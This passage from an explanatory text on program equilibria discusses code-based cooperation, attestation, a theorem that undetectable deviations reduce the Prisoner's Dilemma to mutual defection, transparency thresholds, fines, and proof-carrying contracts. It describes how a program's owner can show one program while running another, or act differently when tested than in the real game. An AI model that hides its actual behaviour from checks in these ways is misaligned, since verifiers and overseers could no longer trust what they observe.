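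Attestation also can't rule out other programs. B's certified program may send "cooperate" while a second program on another computer cancels the order. In principle, A could keep the rest of B's hardware busy to prevent this. If B's machines can do 100 units of work per second and the certified program needs 60, A could demand answers to puzzles that take up the other 40. But A would have to know how much hardware B has, and B could rent more.

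A more practical solution is to keep the passwords and the money out of the second program's reach. The Airlock holds both, so an unattested program elsewhere can't spend from the contract's account. B's owner can still harm A in ways that need no password, such as spreading rumors about A.

### Why invisible changes destroy cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues prove how much it matters whether a program sees the code its opponent actually runs. In their model of *partial transparency*, each program receives a signal about its opponent instead of the opponent's exact code. The signal might be a description, test results, or a certificate that isn't linked to the code that runs.

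A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always switch to a program that makes any chosen move without changing the signal its opponent receives. If both players can do this, every pure equilibrium of the game between programs (one in which each owner picks a single program without randomizing) leads to an outcome that is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

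To prove it, suppose that A and B are in equilibrium and A cooperates:

1. A's owner can switch to a program A′ that defects on the signal A receives about B, while B receives the same signal about A′ as it did about A.
2. B's program gets the same input as before, so it makes the same move.
3. If B cooperates, A's owner now gets 3 instead of 2. If B defects, A's owner gets 0 instead of −1.
4. A's owner gains 1 in either case, so the programs were not in equilibrium after all. A must therefore defect in every equilibrium.
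5. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that B defects.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because programs that always defect ignore their signals.

In this game, cooperation fails if even one player has undetectable deviations, even when the other player's program is completely open. Suppose only A's owner has them. Steps 1 to 4 still show that A defects. B's owner then gets −1 if B cooperates, and could get at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects, so B defects as well.

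The theorem shows why a flawless proof about the wrong program is useless here. If B's owner can show A one program and run another, A receives the same signal whatever B does. The theorem does not apply to CheckBot and DupocBot, but only because they receive the code that will run.

Testing has a similar limit. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if A sees only how B behaves on certain test inputs, B's owner can change what B does on all other inputs. Tests can deter cheating only if B can't tell them from the real game.

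### How much transparency is enough

Cooperation may survive when programs have only partial information about their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues studied this by adapting the same eight programs as before to act on uncertain information. Each program receives a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least α, a measure of its caution.

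The *transparency level* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0% the signal is useless, and at 100% it identifies the opponent. One of the two kinds of signal makes programs look alike if they behave similarly, and the other does so if their code is similar.

Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and behavior-based signals, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 14% for behavior-based signals and 7% for code-based ones. With α = 1, when programs require certainty, full cooperation required full transparency.

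Less cautious programs can therefore cooperate with less information, but they lose DupocBot's protection. Suppose a program with α = 0.8 receives a signal that assigns 80% probability to opponents that provably cooperate and 20% to DefectBot. The program cooperates, and if the opponent is DefectBot, the program's owner gets −1. The proofs about the other candidates are valid, but none of those candidates is the actual opponent.

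These thresholds come from eight tiny programs, so 48% is unlikely to apply to real agents. They also depend on the assumption that DupocBot fails to find certain proofs. If it does find them, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. The general pattern seems more reliable because it appeared with both kinds of signal.

### Fines for broken promises

The theorem leaves the payoffs fixed, so another way to restore cooperation is to change them. Suppose a player who defects is caught with probability p and then pays a fine f. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating in this game, so cooperating becomes the better choice if p × f is greater than 1. The fine must exceed 1 if every defection is caught, and 10 if only one in ten is.

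A fine depends on what a program did, so nobody has to identify the program in advance. It can also cover actions that the specification omitted. Selling A's files earns B 2, so the expected fine must exceed 2 to deter B. But someone must be able to prove that B sold the files, and B's owner must be able to pay.

Henriksen and Filinski, in *Towards PCC for Concurrent and Distributed Systems*, combine fines with proof-carrying code. They start from the problem that a service often depends on outside suppliers whose code nobody can inspect, so no proof can guarantee that the service will work. They treat a contract as a game with rewards and penalties. The certificate shows that a program is never the first to break a contract and that its total balance across all its contracts never falls below zero.

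Suppose a travel agency owes the family €500 if a confirmed room is unavailable. If the hotel owes the agency €500 in that case and must pay first, the agency can cover its fine. If the hotel owes only €200, the agency could be €300 short, and no valid certificate exists unless other income covers the difference. Requiring a proof therefore prevents the agency from certifying a guarantee that it can't pay for because the hotel's guarantee is too small. The proof doesn't make the hotel reliable, and the family may consider €500 poor compensation for a night without a room.

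Henriksen and Filinski argue that proofs are useful even if every failure can be settled with money, because a client who runs someone else's code still wants a guarantee about the code itself. Fines are also of little use when the damage exceeds what the other side can pay. For example, a kernel extension that destroys a company's data could cost the company far more than the extension's author owns.

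A producer could offer a warranty on the certificate itself and pay if it turns out to be false. An insurer could take over this risk for isolated mistakes. A bug like the one Kumar found would be harder to insure against, because it could let forgers deceive many recipients before anyone notices. An insurer that had promised 1,000 recipients €10,000 each might face claims for €10 million in the same week.
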